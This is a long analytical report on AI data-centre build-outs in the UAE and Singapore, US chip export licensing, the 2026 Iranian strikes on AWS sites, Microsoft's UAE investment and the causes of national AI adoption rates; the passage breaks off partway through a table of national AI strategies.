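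The UAE and the US unveiled the 5 GW campus and its first gigawatt in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 leads a group of companies that includes American partners.

The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE. G42 is building it through Khazna, and OpenAI and the software company Oracle are to operate it. Nvidia, the network-equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. It will cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

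Construction began in 2025, and the target for the first 200 MW stayed the same throughout 2026. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the end of the year as the opening date. The date was unchanged in late October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). On 17 November the first phase was still only "supposed to be live this year", in the words of a press release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country Forecast* (2026). (The headline presumably refers to some narrower forecast, because 1 GW is about a twentieth of national demand.)

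Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE could connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models. But the campus is far larger than the UAE alone would need. Microsoft's latest estimate is that about 6.5 million people there use AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity. At that rate, if each of those people asked a chatbot 20 questions a day, answering them would take less than 2 MW on average.

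Video, programming agents and business software use much more computing than a typical question. Even if they raised the total fiftyfold, it would take up less than half of the first 200 MW. Most of the 5 GW therefore has to serve customers abroad or train new models. EconoTimes reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export.

### Why the chips needed licences

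Since 2023 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE. American officials feared that the chips would end up in China, or that Chinese companies would use them remotely. G42 attracted particular attention because of its past ties to China, which The Standard's *Microsoft to invest over US$15bln in UAE* mentions.

US export rules sort countries into groups, and the UAE belonged to D:4, which exists to control missile technology. *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a guide by the American law firm Covington, explains that the chip controls covered all countries in that group unless they also belonged to certain favoured groups. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the extension.

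Microsoft and G42 signed a binding agreement in April 2024 that commits both to meet or exceed American standards. According to Microsoft, it covers computer and building security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers' identities. The company says the licences it received in September 2025 required "updated and stringent" safeguards, but it doesn't describe them.

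The UAE's government also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, The Straits Times reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes the second promise as "matching investments" in AI infrastructure in the United States. That promise seems to be one of the conditions for access to chips, since it does nothing to protect them from theft.

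### The approved list of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries but kept the licence requirement for AI chips. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts UAE government agencies and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It also temporarily exempts G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42. The exemption for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned companies or contractors, and universities and start-ups not on the list still have to apply for a licence.

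G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or get a new approval. The law firm Morgan Lewis' guide, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase. (The guide also gives the expiry as 270 days after 6 April, but 6 April is already 270 days after the rule took effect.) Five days after the change, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. A sale might help G42 qualify, but without a definition nobody outside the US government can be sure how large it would need to be.

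The United States cited both the UAE's handling of chips and its help in the 2026 war with Iran as reasons for the change. The same rule also eased exports of military equipment and satellites.

In November the United States added a restriction on renting out computing power. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and some other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. One Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, scores 4,992, so the threshold equals about 2,400 A100s.

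This restriction applies worldwide, and the July exemptions don't override it. They exempt approved companies only from the licence requirement for sending chips to the UAE, not from the rules about who uses the chips and for what. G42 could therefore import chips without a licence for an Emirati bank to use, but its supplier would need a licence if it knew that G42 planned to rent several thousand of them to a Chinese company.

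### How many chips

The best figures come from Microsoft, which counts chips in A100 equivalents. By November 2025 it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, a mix of A100s and two newer models, under licences from the Biden administration. Licences issued in September 2025 let it ship the equivalent of another 60,400 as GB300s. The total of 81,900 is an upper limit, because it includes chips that Microsoft had permission to ship but may not have sent.

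The new licences would almost quadruple Microsoft's computing power in the UAE, because the additional chips have nearly three times the power of the existing ones. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* incorrectly describes the licences as "nearly tripling" it.

A GB300 is about 8 to 12 times as fast as an A100, depending on the kind of calculation. The 60,400 A100 equivalents are therefore probably 5,000 to 7,500 GB300s, which would draw 10 to 15 MW before cooling. Stargate UAE is much larger, and its first 200 MW could power 80,000 to 100,000 GB300s.

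In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce authorised G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, five to seven times Microsoft's September allowance. These would draw about 70 MW, roughly a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase. News reports in May 2025 gave a figure of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the whole country, but this came from a draft agreement and did not represent chips licensed or delivered.

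Approvals became a poorer guide to deliveries after July 2026, because the companies on the list can now import chips without applying for licences. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to announce.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near an AWS data centre in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage, according to an AWS statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

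AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", as 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports. (The headline mentions missiles, but Amazon later confirmed that drones had done the damage.)

Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others running. AWS has three zones in the UAE. On 15 September, six months after the strikes, it announced that it couldn't restore data held only in one of them. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) also reports that AWS's whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS is replacing the damaged equipment but has given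 no date for full service.

Separate zones protect well against accidents, which rarely strike two places at once, but less well against an enemy who targets several sites on the same night. Customers who want protection from war need a copy of their data in another country, which costs more and may conflict with rules on keeping data in the country.

### A campus spread across the country

Iran also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus. In April its armed forces released a video with a purported map of Stargate UAE's location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran attacked during the war.

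By September the UAE was revising its plans, six people told Reuters for the report in The Straits Times. The original design put all 5 GW on one site of 26 square kilometres. The new one would probably spread most of the capacity across the country, with some data centres underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. Planners are also adding defences against drones and missiles, and may use blast-resistant concrete and extra backup systems for power and cooling.

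G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continually reviews the details. The two accounts are compatible, because Reuters' sources also expected the first phase to go ahead, with some added protection. The changes mainly affect the 4 GW planned after that. Reuters couldn't establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

Spreading a campus across cities would make training a model much harder, because the thousands of chips involved have to exchange results constantly. Answering users' questions is easier to divide, since a few chips can handle each request. A scattered campus would therefore suit the UAE's plan to sell AI services better than it would suit a company that wants to train the largest models there.

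### Microsoft's $15.2 billion

Microsoft, which publishes the ranking, is a large investor in the UAE, which it ranks first. It plans to spend $15.2 billion there between 2023 and the end of 2029. Its breakdown of the sum, in rounded figures, is as follows.

| | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in G42 | $1.5 billion | – | $1.5 billion |
| Data centres and other capital spending | $4.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
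| Local running costs and cost of goods sold | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Total | $7.3 billion | $7.9 billion | $15.2 billion |

Two thirds of the money is for data centres and similar infrastructure. Almost a quarter is for running costs and the cost of what Microsoft sells, which the company counts as investment, although most people wouldn't.

Microsoft's minority stake in G42 ties it to the UAE's leadership as well as to the country's market. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board as part of the investment, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).

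### What the investment means for the ranking

Microsoft has used the ranking to defend its spending. In November 2025, a week after the first edition came out, it cited the UAE's first place in the post announcing the $15.2 billion investment. It concluded that its challenge in the UAE was "keeping pace" with demand, not getting ahead of it. Smith made the same argument in an interview quoted by The Standard, calling the investment "critical to meet the demand here for the use of AI".

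The AI user share is weak evidence for that argument, even if it is accurate. It measures the number of people using AI, not how much computing they use, and ordinary chatbot questions need very little. Demand from businesses, governments and foreign customers could still fill Microsoft's data centres, but the ranking doesn't measure that demand.

A high rank for the UAE also helps Microsoft by pleasing a government that is both a customer and a business partner, and it may reassure shareholders about the company's spending in a region at war. Microsoft is therefore not a neutral source for the figure.

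Microsoft's investment in the UAE doesn't mean it inflated the country's ranking. If the company favoured countries where it invests, India should rank higher. In December 2025 Microsoft promised to spend $17.5 billion in India from 2026 to 2029, more than twice what it plans to spend in the UAE over the same four years. Yet India was 64th in the January ranking. The UAE is also a small part of Microsoft's business. The company's capital spending there averages about $1.4 billion a year, less than 2% of what it spent on infrastructure worldwide in its 2025 financial year.

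A subtler bias is harder to rule out. The estimate depends on many choices, such as whether to cap the device factor. Researchers often look harder for mistakes in a result their employer would dislike than in one it would welcome, and they can do this without noticing. Such a bias could have decided whether the UAE or Singapore ranked higher in the first edition, but it could hardly have produced the UAE's lead over Norway.

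The main reasons to doubt the UAE's figure, such as the guesswork about phones and labourers, would be just as strong if a university had produced it, but a university would probably have had to show its inputs. Microsoft could remove much of the suspicion by publishing the UAE's device factor, mobile ratio and opt-in rate, none of which would reveal anything about an individual user.

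## Data centres in Singapore

Singapore has roughly three to six times as much working data-centre capacity as the UAE, but far less room to add more. Singapore's government decides who may build and how much power they get. Since pausing new projects in 2019, it has awarded about 280 MW in public competitions, not much more than the 200 MW due in the first phase of Stargate UAE.

### Capacity and electricity use

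In February 2026 the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that the country's data centres had a total capacity of more than 1.4 GW. By September the figure was more than 1.6 GW, according to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026). That looks like fast growth, but the newer figure includes 200 MW that the government had awarded only in August, as Lee (2026), in *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*, reports. The winners have yet to build those data centres, so working capacity is still about 1.4 GW. It was also 1.4 GW in May 2024, according to EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one-third*. (EDB is the Economic Development Board, the agency that attracts investment.)

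The share of national electricity that data centres use is less certain. MCI (2021), the digital ministry under its old name, put it at 5.3% in 2019 and about 7% in 2020. Janil Puthucheary, a minister of state, later repeated the 7% figure in *Opening Remarks by SMS Janil Puthucheary at ATxSummit Digital Sustainability Forum*. In January 2025 a member of parliament asked the trade ministry what the share would be after the planned expansion. MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025) gives no percentage and states only that the growth fits the government's projection that emissions will peak in 2028.

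The official 7% share of electricity use is hard to reconcile with 1.4 GW of data centre capacity. Running 1.4 GW all year takes about 12.3 terawatt-hours, or 21% of the 58 terawatt-hours that Singapore used in 2024, according to the Energy Market Authority's *Energy Consumption*. Data centres rarely run at full capacity, because operators keep a margin and new halls fill slowly, but a 7% share would mean that they average only a third of it. Malaysia's data centres were using 54% of their approved maximum in April 2026, according to EdgeProp's *Malaysia’s data centres using only half approved power, water capacity, says minister* (2026). At that rate, data centres would use about 11% of Singapore's electricity. The official figure may be old, or it may leave out some sites that companies run for themselves.

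### Which resources are scarce

Singapore has enough power stations for now. EMA (2025) recorded peak demand of 8.2 GW in July 2025 and wants supply to exceed the peak by at least 27%. It expects a margin of 52% in 2030, or 32% if data centres and advanced factories grow quickly. With fast growth, the margin would fall to 18% in 2031 and 9% in 2034, but that projection excludes imported electricity and any power stations that companies haven't yet planned.

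Singapore gets about 95% of its electricity from gas and less than 3% from renewables, according to South China Morning Post's *Singapore boosts green power to record high*. At full load, 200 MW of gas-fired generation would emit about 0.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a little over 1% of what Singapore plans to emit in 2030. The government hopes to meet about a third of demand with clean electricity imports by 2035, but most import projects are at an early stage.

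Land is the other limit. The original plan for the Abu Dhabi campus covered 26 square kilometres, which would be about 3.5% of Singapore.

### From the 2019 pause to the 2026 awards

| Date | Step | New capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Pause on new data centres | None |
| July 2022 | Pilot call for applications opens | – |
| July 2023 | Pilot awards | About 80 MW |
| May 2024 | Green Data Centre Roadmap | At least 300 MW promised, and another 200 MW for operators using green energy |
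| October 2025 | Plan for a data-centre park on Jurong Island | Up to 700 MW |
| December 2025 | Second call opens | At least 200 MW on offer |
| August 2026 | Second awards | 200 MW |

The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the strain on energy and land, according to *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (Koh, 2026). In 2022 it replaced the pause with a competition, which drew more than 20 proposals. The four winners were Microsoft, the American operator Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a joint bid by ByteDance and the Australian operator AirTrunk. Microsoft therefore has a commercial interest in Singapore's data centres as well as the UAE's.

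EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre* (2023) gives a target of 12 to 18 months for allocating more capacity, but the next awards took 37 months. The Green Data Centre Roadmap came out in between and promised at least 300 MW "in the near term". Mah, in *Is Singapore doing enough in the data centre race?*, points out that the roadmap isn't designed to attract ever larger sites or to make Singapore a centre for training AI models.

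The second call again drew more than 20 proposals. On 21 August 2026 the government provisionally gave 50 MW each to two American companies, Equinix and Digital Realty, and two companies based in Singapore, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. For comparison, the average data centre proposed in Southeast Asia needs 106 MW, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Southeast Asian data-centre power demand is set to explode*.

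Equinix won a data centre award in 2023 and expects to open the site by the end of 2026, so the latest winners may not open theirs until about 2029. According to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026), the government will consider whether to hold a third call in 18 to 24 months, which means by 2028 at the latest.

MDDI (2026) told parliament in March that there was no fixed upper limit on long-run data centre capacity. In September, when a member asked whether the ministry would revise the 300 MW, MDDI (2026) promised "measured" growth but gave no new number. It is unclear whether the 200 MW awarded in August counts towards the 300 MW, the extra 200 MW for green energy, or partly towards each.

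### How the government chooses

Under the second call, described in EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025), a winner's total energy use can be at most 1.25 times what its computers use when fully loaded, down from 1.3 times in 2023. For 200 MW of computing, the stricter limit reduces the power allowed for cooling and other overhead by 10 MW. The computers must also meet a national efficiency standard, which matters because a site with excellent cooling can still waste power on old or idle servers.

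At least half of a new site's power must come from approved green sources. The examples include biomethane, low-carbon ammonia or hydrogen, fuel cells with carbon capture, and solar panels on the sides of buildings. Imported electricity and ordinary solar farms aren't among them, presumably because the government wants operators to add new clean power instead of buying up the little the grid has.

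The opposition politician Dennis Tan thinks 50% is too low. He told parliament in February that Ireland requires data centres to match 80% of their power with renewables, according to The Online Citizen's *Dennis Tan calls for sustainable AI growth and a just green transition* (2026). But Ireland has a lot of wind power and Singapore has almost none, so 50% may well be harder to reach in Singapore than 80% is in Ireland.

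Dennis Tan also worried that data centres would outbid households for electricity. Lee reports that in October a minister, Tan Kiat How, responded to similar concerns by saying that data centres don't buy at the regulated household rate and so won't raise household bills. This only partly answers the concern, because data centres and households depend on the same power stations and imported gas, and heavy demand from data centres could make electricity more expensive to produce for everyone.

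Applicants must also show how Singapore would benefit. They state how much they will invest and spend, and offer extras such as joint research, training or help for local companies. Their plans should strengthen Singapore as a hub for AI and improve its international connections. The government judges applications "holistically" and doesn't publish how much each criterion counts, so outsiders can't tell whether a very clean data centre would beat a less clean one that brought more research jobs. A company with an unusually valuable project can also approach the government through a scheme outside the competition.

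The Digital Infrastructure Bill, which parliament passed on 7 October 2026, lets the government turn winners' promises into licence conditions. Tan Kiat How said that Singapore was "not seeking to attract every megawatt" and that the owners of scarce capacity had to deliver what they had promised. Every data centre with at least 3 MW of computing equipment will need a licence and must meet an efficiency limit that the government has not yet set.

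The limit will apply to old data centres too, and upgrading them can add capacity without new land. For example, an older site might run 30 MW of computers and use 45 MW in total. If better cooling cuts the total to 39 MW, the site can add 4.6 MW of computers at the new efficiency without drawing more power than before. MDDI has mentioned such upgrades as a possible source of growth.

### Twenty hectares on Jurong Island

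All four of the latest winners will build on Jurong Island, which is full of refineries and chemical plants. The state landlord JTC has set aside 20 hectares there for a low-carbon data-centre park and about 300 hectares for new energy projects, according to EDB's *Jurong Island to host Singapore's largest green data centre park*. Companies could make or import hydrogen and ammonia close to the data centres that need them.

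The Jurong Island park could hold up to 700 MW, according to EDB's *Jurong Island marks 25 years with new low-carbon partnerships*. That is 35 MW per hectare, about 18 times the density of the original plan for the Abu Dhabi campus, though the two aren't quite comparable because a campus may include power plants and open ground. A density like Jurong's requires tall buildings and liquid cooling.

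PFI's *Jurong to house 700MW DC park* describes the 700 MW as additional to the 300 MW in the roadmap. Adding the two would probably count some capacity twice, because the August winners' 200 MW is going to the same island, presumably to the same park. There is no clear date for filling the park. EDB's *Data centre testbed powered by green energy among new projects* reports that JTC and the National University of Singapore planned to begin a study in 2026 for a small test data centre on the site, which would run on sources such as solar power and biofuels.

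### Johor and Batam

Singapore's restrictions led some operators to build in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Reccessary's *Singapore aims to expand data center capacity 35% by green strategies*. In Malaysia, this growth is centred on Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Early in 2025, Johor had 11 projects with a total capacity of 2,248 MW, while the area around Kuala Lumpur had eight with 108 MW, according to The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025).

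Much of that capacity wasn't yet in use at the end of 2024, when all of Malaysia's data centres together drew only 434.5 MW. By April 2026 they were drawing 1,102 MW. The increase was more than twice the capacity Singapore has awarded since 2019.

Malaysia's data centres probably already use more electricity than Singapore's. They consume about 10.5 terawatt-hours a year, according to *Data centres guzzle one third Malaysia’s electricity 2035* (Ikram and Achariam, 2026). Singapore's would have to run at 86% of capacity all year to match that. Forecasts for 2035 vary widely. Malaysia's energy ministry expects the country's data centres to use 73 terawatt-hours, a third of its electricity and equal to a constant load of 8.4 GW. Wood Mackenzie expects a load of 4.5 GW in Malaysia and 1.9 GW in Singapore.

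For many purposes, a data centre in Johor is as good as one in Singapore, because a signal takes less than a millisecond to travel 60 kilometres through optical fibre and back. The same is true of Batam, an Indonesian island about 20 kilometres south of Singapore, where several operators have built or planned data centres in a special economic zone at Nongsa. Wood Mackenzie estimates that a large data centre's electricity costs about US$123 million a year in Singapore and US$42 million in Indonesia, although Batam has its own grid, so its prices may differ from the national figure.

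Some of this spillover is deliberate. When the government announced the pilot awards in 2023, it praised the winners for "linking with offshore DCs" to complement capacity in Singapore. An operator can keep a bank's payment system in Singapore and put bulk storage or model training in Johor.

Singapore keeps the work that depends on network connections, reliability or proximity to customers. Many of the undersea cables between Asia, Europe and the Pacific land there, and in 2023 the government set a goal of doubling the number of landings within ten years. Wood Mackenzie says the country remains popular despite the cost because its grid is reliable. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run cloud regions there, though this advantage has shrunk since Amazon opened a region in Malaysia in 2024 and Microsoft did the same in 2025.

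Regional head offices have also stayed in Singapore, and they can make the country look like a bigger user of chips than it is. In Nvidia's 2025 financial year, customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for about 18% of revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%, because companies used their Singapore offices to pay for chips that went elsewhere.

### American chip rules

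Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia faced looser American chip controls than the UAE. Under the October 2023 rules, exporters could generally send advanced AI chips to all three without a licence, unless the buyer had its headquarters in China or another restricted country. A Chinese company therefore couldn't buy the chips for its own data centre in Johor, but it could rent them from a non-Chinese operator.

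Smuggling was a separate worry. In February 2025 Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone on to Malaysia. Later that year Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips.

Since 19 November 2026, the US licence rule for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies has restricted such renting. As few as 200 to 300 GB300s reach its threshold. These fit into three to five cabinets and draw about half a megawatt, so the rule covers small installations as well as giant campuses. The average award in Singapore's 2023 pilot was 20 MW, about 40 times as much.

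The rule could affect at least one of those awards, because ByteDance is a Chinese company. The effect depends largely on what the site contains, since a data centre that stores and delivers TikTok videos needs few advanced AI chips. None of the four winners in August 2026 is Chinese, but the government chose them three months before the rule took effect and hasn't linked the choice to American policy.

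The rule began only weeks ago, so its effect on Singapore is still largely unknown. Johor probably has more to lose, since it has far more new space to fill and ByteDance is among the companies that have expanded there. If Chinese customers stop renting chips in Johor, operators headquartered in Singapore could lose income even though their Singapore sites stay full. Space in Johor might also become cheaper, giving other customers another reason to leave Singapore.

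## What other countries show about the causes

The United States has more data-centre capacity than any other country, and its companies build most of the leading AI models. Yet it ranked 24th in the second half of 2025, with an AI user share of 28.3%. South Korea, Finland and New Zealand also help test whether national policy explains high AI use.

### Data centres and the number of users

A chatbot can answer from another continent with little delay. A signal takes just over a tenth of a second to travel from New Zealand to California and back, and New Zealand ranked seventh in January.

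The United States and China together hold 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to the first edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Waters (2026), in *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*, cites International Energy Agency estimates of 53.7 GW for the United States and 31.9 GW for China. That leaves about 14 GW for all other countries. The table divides capacity by working-age population and uses local estimates for Singapore and the UAE.

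| Country | Data-centre capacity | Watts per working-age person | AI user share, Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1.4 GW | About 310 | 58.6% |
| United States | 53.7 GW | About 240 | 26.3% |
| China | 31.9 GW | About 33 | 15.4% |
| UAE | 0.25–0.5 GW | About 30–60 | 59.4% |

Singapore had at least five times as much capacity per person as the UAE but a nearly equal AI user share. The United States had at least four times as much capacity per person as the UAE but less than half its AI user share.

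The sources don't all count the same data centres. The World Bank counts only co-location centres, which rent space to several customers, and estimates that upper-middle-income countries have 18% of the world total. The International Energy Agency estimates that China, which is in that income group, has about a third of the world total by itself. The World Bank puts 77% of co-location capacity in high-income countries. Because data centres and AI use are both more common in rich countries, they will tend to be correlated worldwide even if neither causes the other.

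Building AI models doesn't explain the ranking either. According to Microsoft, only seven countries have a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. Their AI user shares averaged 30% in early 2025, about half the shares in the UAE and Singapore.

Microsoft has given two accounts of the role of infrastructure. In its summary of the first edition, it wrote that the UAE, Singapore, Norway and Ireland led "even without frontier-level model development or data centers", although Singapore has many data centers. In January it listed early investment in digital infrastructure as the first reason for the lead. The accounts are compatible if "digital infrastructure" means internet connections and online services. That meaning would exclude Abu Dhabi's giant data center campus, which was built too late to explain the lead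 anyway.

Iranian attacks in March 2026 knocked out much of Amazon's data-centre capacity in the UAE, but this evidently didn't stop people there from using chatbots. Microsoft's estimate of AI use in the country rose from 70.1% to 73.3% between the first and second quarters. This evidence is imperfect, because other companies' data centres kept running and the estimate wouldn't show an interruption of a few days.

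### Employers that must keep data at home

Local data centres matter more to hospitals, banks and government departments. UAE law generally bars health providers from storing patient data abroad, and banks must keep their main customer records in the country. An employer under such rules may be unable to use an AI service that runs only in Europe. Microsoft opened cloud regions in the UAE in 2019 and Amazon in 2022, so the country had this kind of infrastructure before it took the lead in AI use.

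The effect on the ranking is probably modest. If 15% of working-age people worked for employers that need local data centres, and a local service raised AI use among them from 50% to 80%, the national share would rise by 4.5 percentage points. The UAE's lead over Norway in January was 17.6 points. The effect would be smaller if many of these employees already used ChatGPT on their own phones, because Microsoft would already count them.

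Local cloud regions are also common in countries with much lower AI use. The United States, Germany and Japan each have several, and their rates of AI use in January were 28.3%, 28.6% and 19.1%. Singapore has no general rule requiring companies to keep data in the country, so its employers depend less on local data centres.

### South Korea's rise

South Korea is Microsoft's best evidence that policy affects AI use. Its AI user share rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second, and the country climbed from 25th place to 18th. Microsoft attributes the rise to national policy, better Korean-language models, and a craze for AI-generated images.

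The policy explanation doesn't fit the dates well. Microsoft describes a move from July to November 2025 towards "concrete, institutionalized action". In September the government set up a National AI Strategy Committee that brings ministries together, and late in the year it announced plans for more AI-focused science high schools outside the big cities. Neither step gave many adults a reason to try a chatbot before the end of December.

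Microsoft also lists the AI Basic Act among these measures, but South Korea's parliament passed that law in December 2024 and it took effect in January 2026, both outside the half-year in question. In August 2025, parliament scaled back one AI policy by revoking the official status of the AI textbooks that schools had begun using in March.

Much of South Korea's growth happened before any of this. Microsoft reports that the number of users had grown by more than 80% since October 2024. (A chart in the same report labels this growth "H1 2025 to H2 2025", which can't be right, because the share rose only 19% between those periods, from 25.9% to 30.7%.) If 30.7% reflects growth of 80%, the share in October 2024 would have been about 17%. It then rose roughly nine points to the average for early 2025 and another five to the average for late 2025. So about two thirds of the increase came before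 the half-year that Microsoft singles out.

Improvements in language models fit this longer rise well. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft calls GPT-4o "the turning point". OpenAI released it in May 2024 and gave free users limited access from the start, but Microsoft dates its release to all users to April 2025. Microsoft may have confused this with the release of GPT-4o's image generator, which OpenAI added in March 2025 and opened to free users around the start of April. A chart in Microsoft's May edition dates GPT-4o to August 2024.

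GPT-5 came out in August 2025, during the half-year when South Korea's AI use rose. In its May edition, Microsoft credits GPT-5 for the increase and doesn't mention the committee or the law when explaining it. GPT-5 is a better explanation than policy, but it should apply to other countries too. The table shows how much AI use grew in several of them, relative to its starting level.

| Country | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Relative growth |
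|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 19% |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 10.7% | 18% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 14% |
| Poland | 26.4% | 28.5% | 8% |
| Greece | 17.7% | 19.1% | 8% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 38.9% | 7% |
| Finland | 25.6% | 27.3% | 7% |

AI use grew faster in South Korea, Thailand and Japan than in Britain or America, as one would expect if models had improved in languages other than English. But it grew no faster in Poland, Greece and Finland than in the English-speaking countries. Models may already have been good enough in European languages, or something else may explain the faster growth in Asia.

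Microsoft's evidence for the wider Asian trend is also thin. The company cites a benchmark that covers 14 languages besides English. The benchmark includes the main language of only three of the 15 economies that Microsoft lists as having the fastest growth in AI use between early 2025 and early 2026: South Korea, Japan and El Salvador. It does not cover Thai, Vietnamese, Turkish or Persian.

The image craze took place in April 2025, when South Koreans shared pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Whether it could have contributed to growth in the second half of the year depends on how Microsoft combines its monthly data. Suppose the craze led 4% of working-age people to start using AI on 1 April, and all of them kept using it. If Microsoft averages monthly shares, they would add two percentage points to the figure for January to June and four to the figure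 for July to December, so the craze would account for two points of growth. If Microsoft counts everyone who used AI at least once in a half-year, they would add four points to both figures and nothing to the growth.

AI use in South Korea has kept rising, to 37.1% in early 2026 and 40.6% in the spring. The AI Basic Act was in force for most of that time, but it is unlikely to have led people to start using ChatGPT, because it mainly promotes the industry and sets duties for companies, such as labelling AI-generated content.

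### A statistical estimate of the effect of language

Language is one of the few proposed causes that researchers have tested statistically. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) looks at countries whose main language has little text online. AI models learn from text, so they usually perform worse in these languages.

The researchers sorted languages into three groups. English, Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese are "high-resource"; Arabic, Korean and Danish are "mid-resource"; most of the world's other languages are "low-resource". They labeled each country by its dominant language and compared low-resource countries with the rest. Their main model gives more weight to comparison countries that resemble the low-resource ones in income, electricity, internet access and age structure.

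Before these adjustments, the AI user share was 9.9% in low-resource countries and 21.3% elsewhere, a gap of 11.4 points. After them, it was 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8). Without the language barrier, about 12% of people in low-resource countries would use AI instead of 10%. Language accounts for a fifth or less of the original gap.

Even for this effect, the evidence is only moderate. The confidence interval just includes zero in two of the four methods the researchers tried. After weighting, the comparison group has an effective size of only about 21 countries. The model doesn't include literacy or schooling, which may well be lower where people speak a low-resource language.

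Another problem is that Microsoft gives some countries a shared average. The researchers label Benin high-resource and Burkina Faso low-resource, but both have the same West African average of 8.7%, so comparing them can't reveal an effect of language. In the summary of its first edition, Microsoft names Malawi as a country where language limits AI use, but Malawi's figure is also an average, shared with Portuguese-speaking Angola and others.

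*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) repeats the finding that use is 20% lower than expected in low-resource countries, without making a new estimate. The effect is much too small to explain why the UAE's share is more than twice that of Saudi Arabia, where the main language is also Arabic, or why Singapore's is more than twice that of the United States.

### Countries with early and late AI strategies

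If an early national strategy led to high AI use, countries that wrote one in 2017 should be well ahead of countries that waited. The table lists nine countries by the year of their first national AI strategy. The survey figures come from Eurostat and cover only three of the nine.

| Country | First AI strategy | Microsoft, Jan–Jun 2025 | Microsoft, Jul–Dec 2025 | Eurostat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
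| Canada | 2017 | 33.5% | 35.0% | – |
| Finland | 2017 | 25.6% | 27.3% | 46% |
| UAE | 2017 | 59.4% | 64.0% | – |
| Denmark | 2019 | 26.6% | 28.7% | 48% |
| Singapore | 2019 | 58.6% | 60.9% | – |
| South Korea | 2019 | 25.9% | 30.7% | – |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 23.7% | 26.2% | – |
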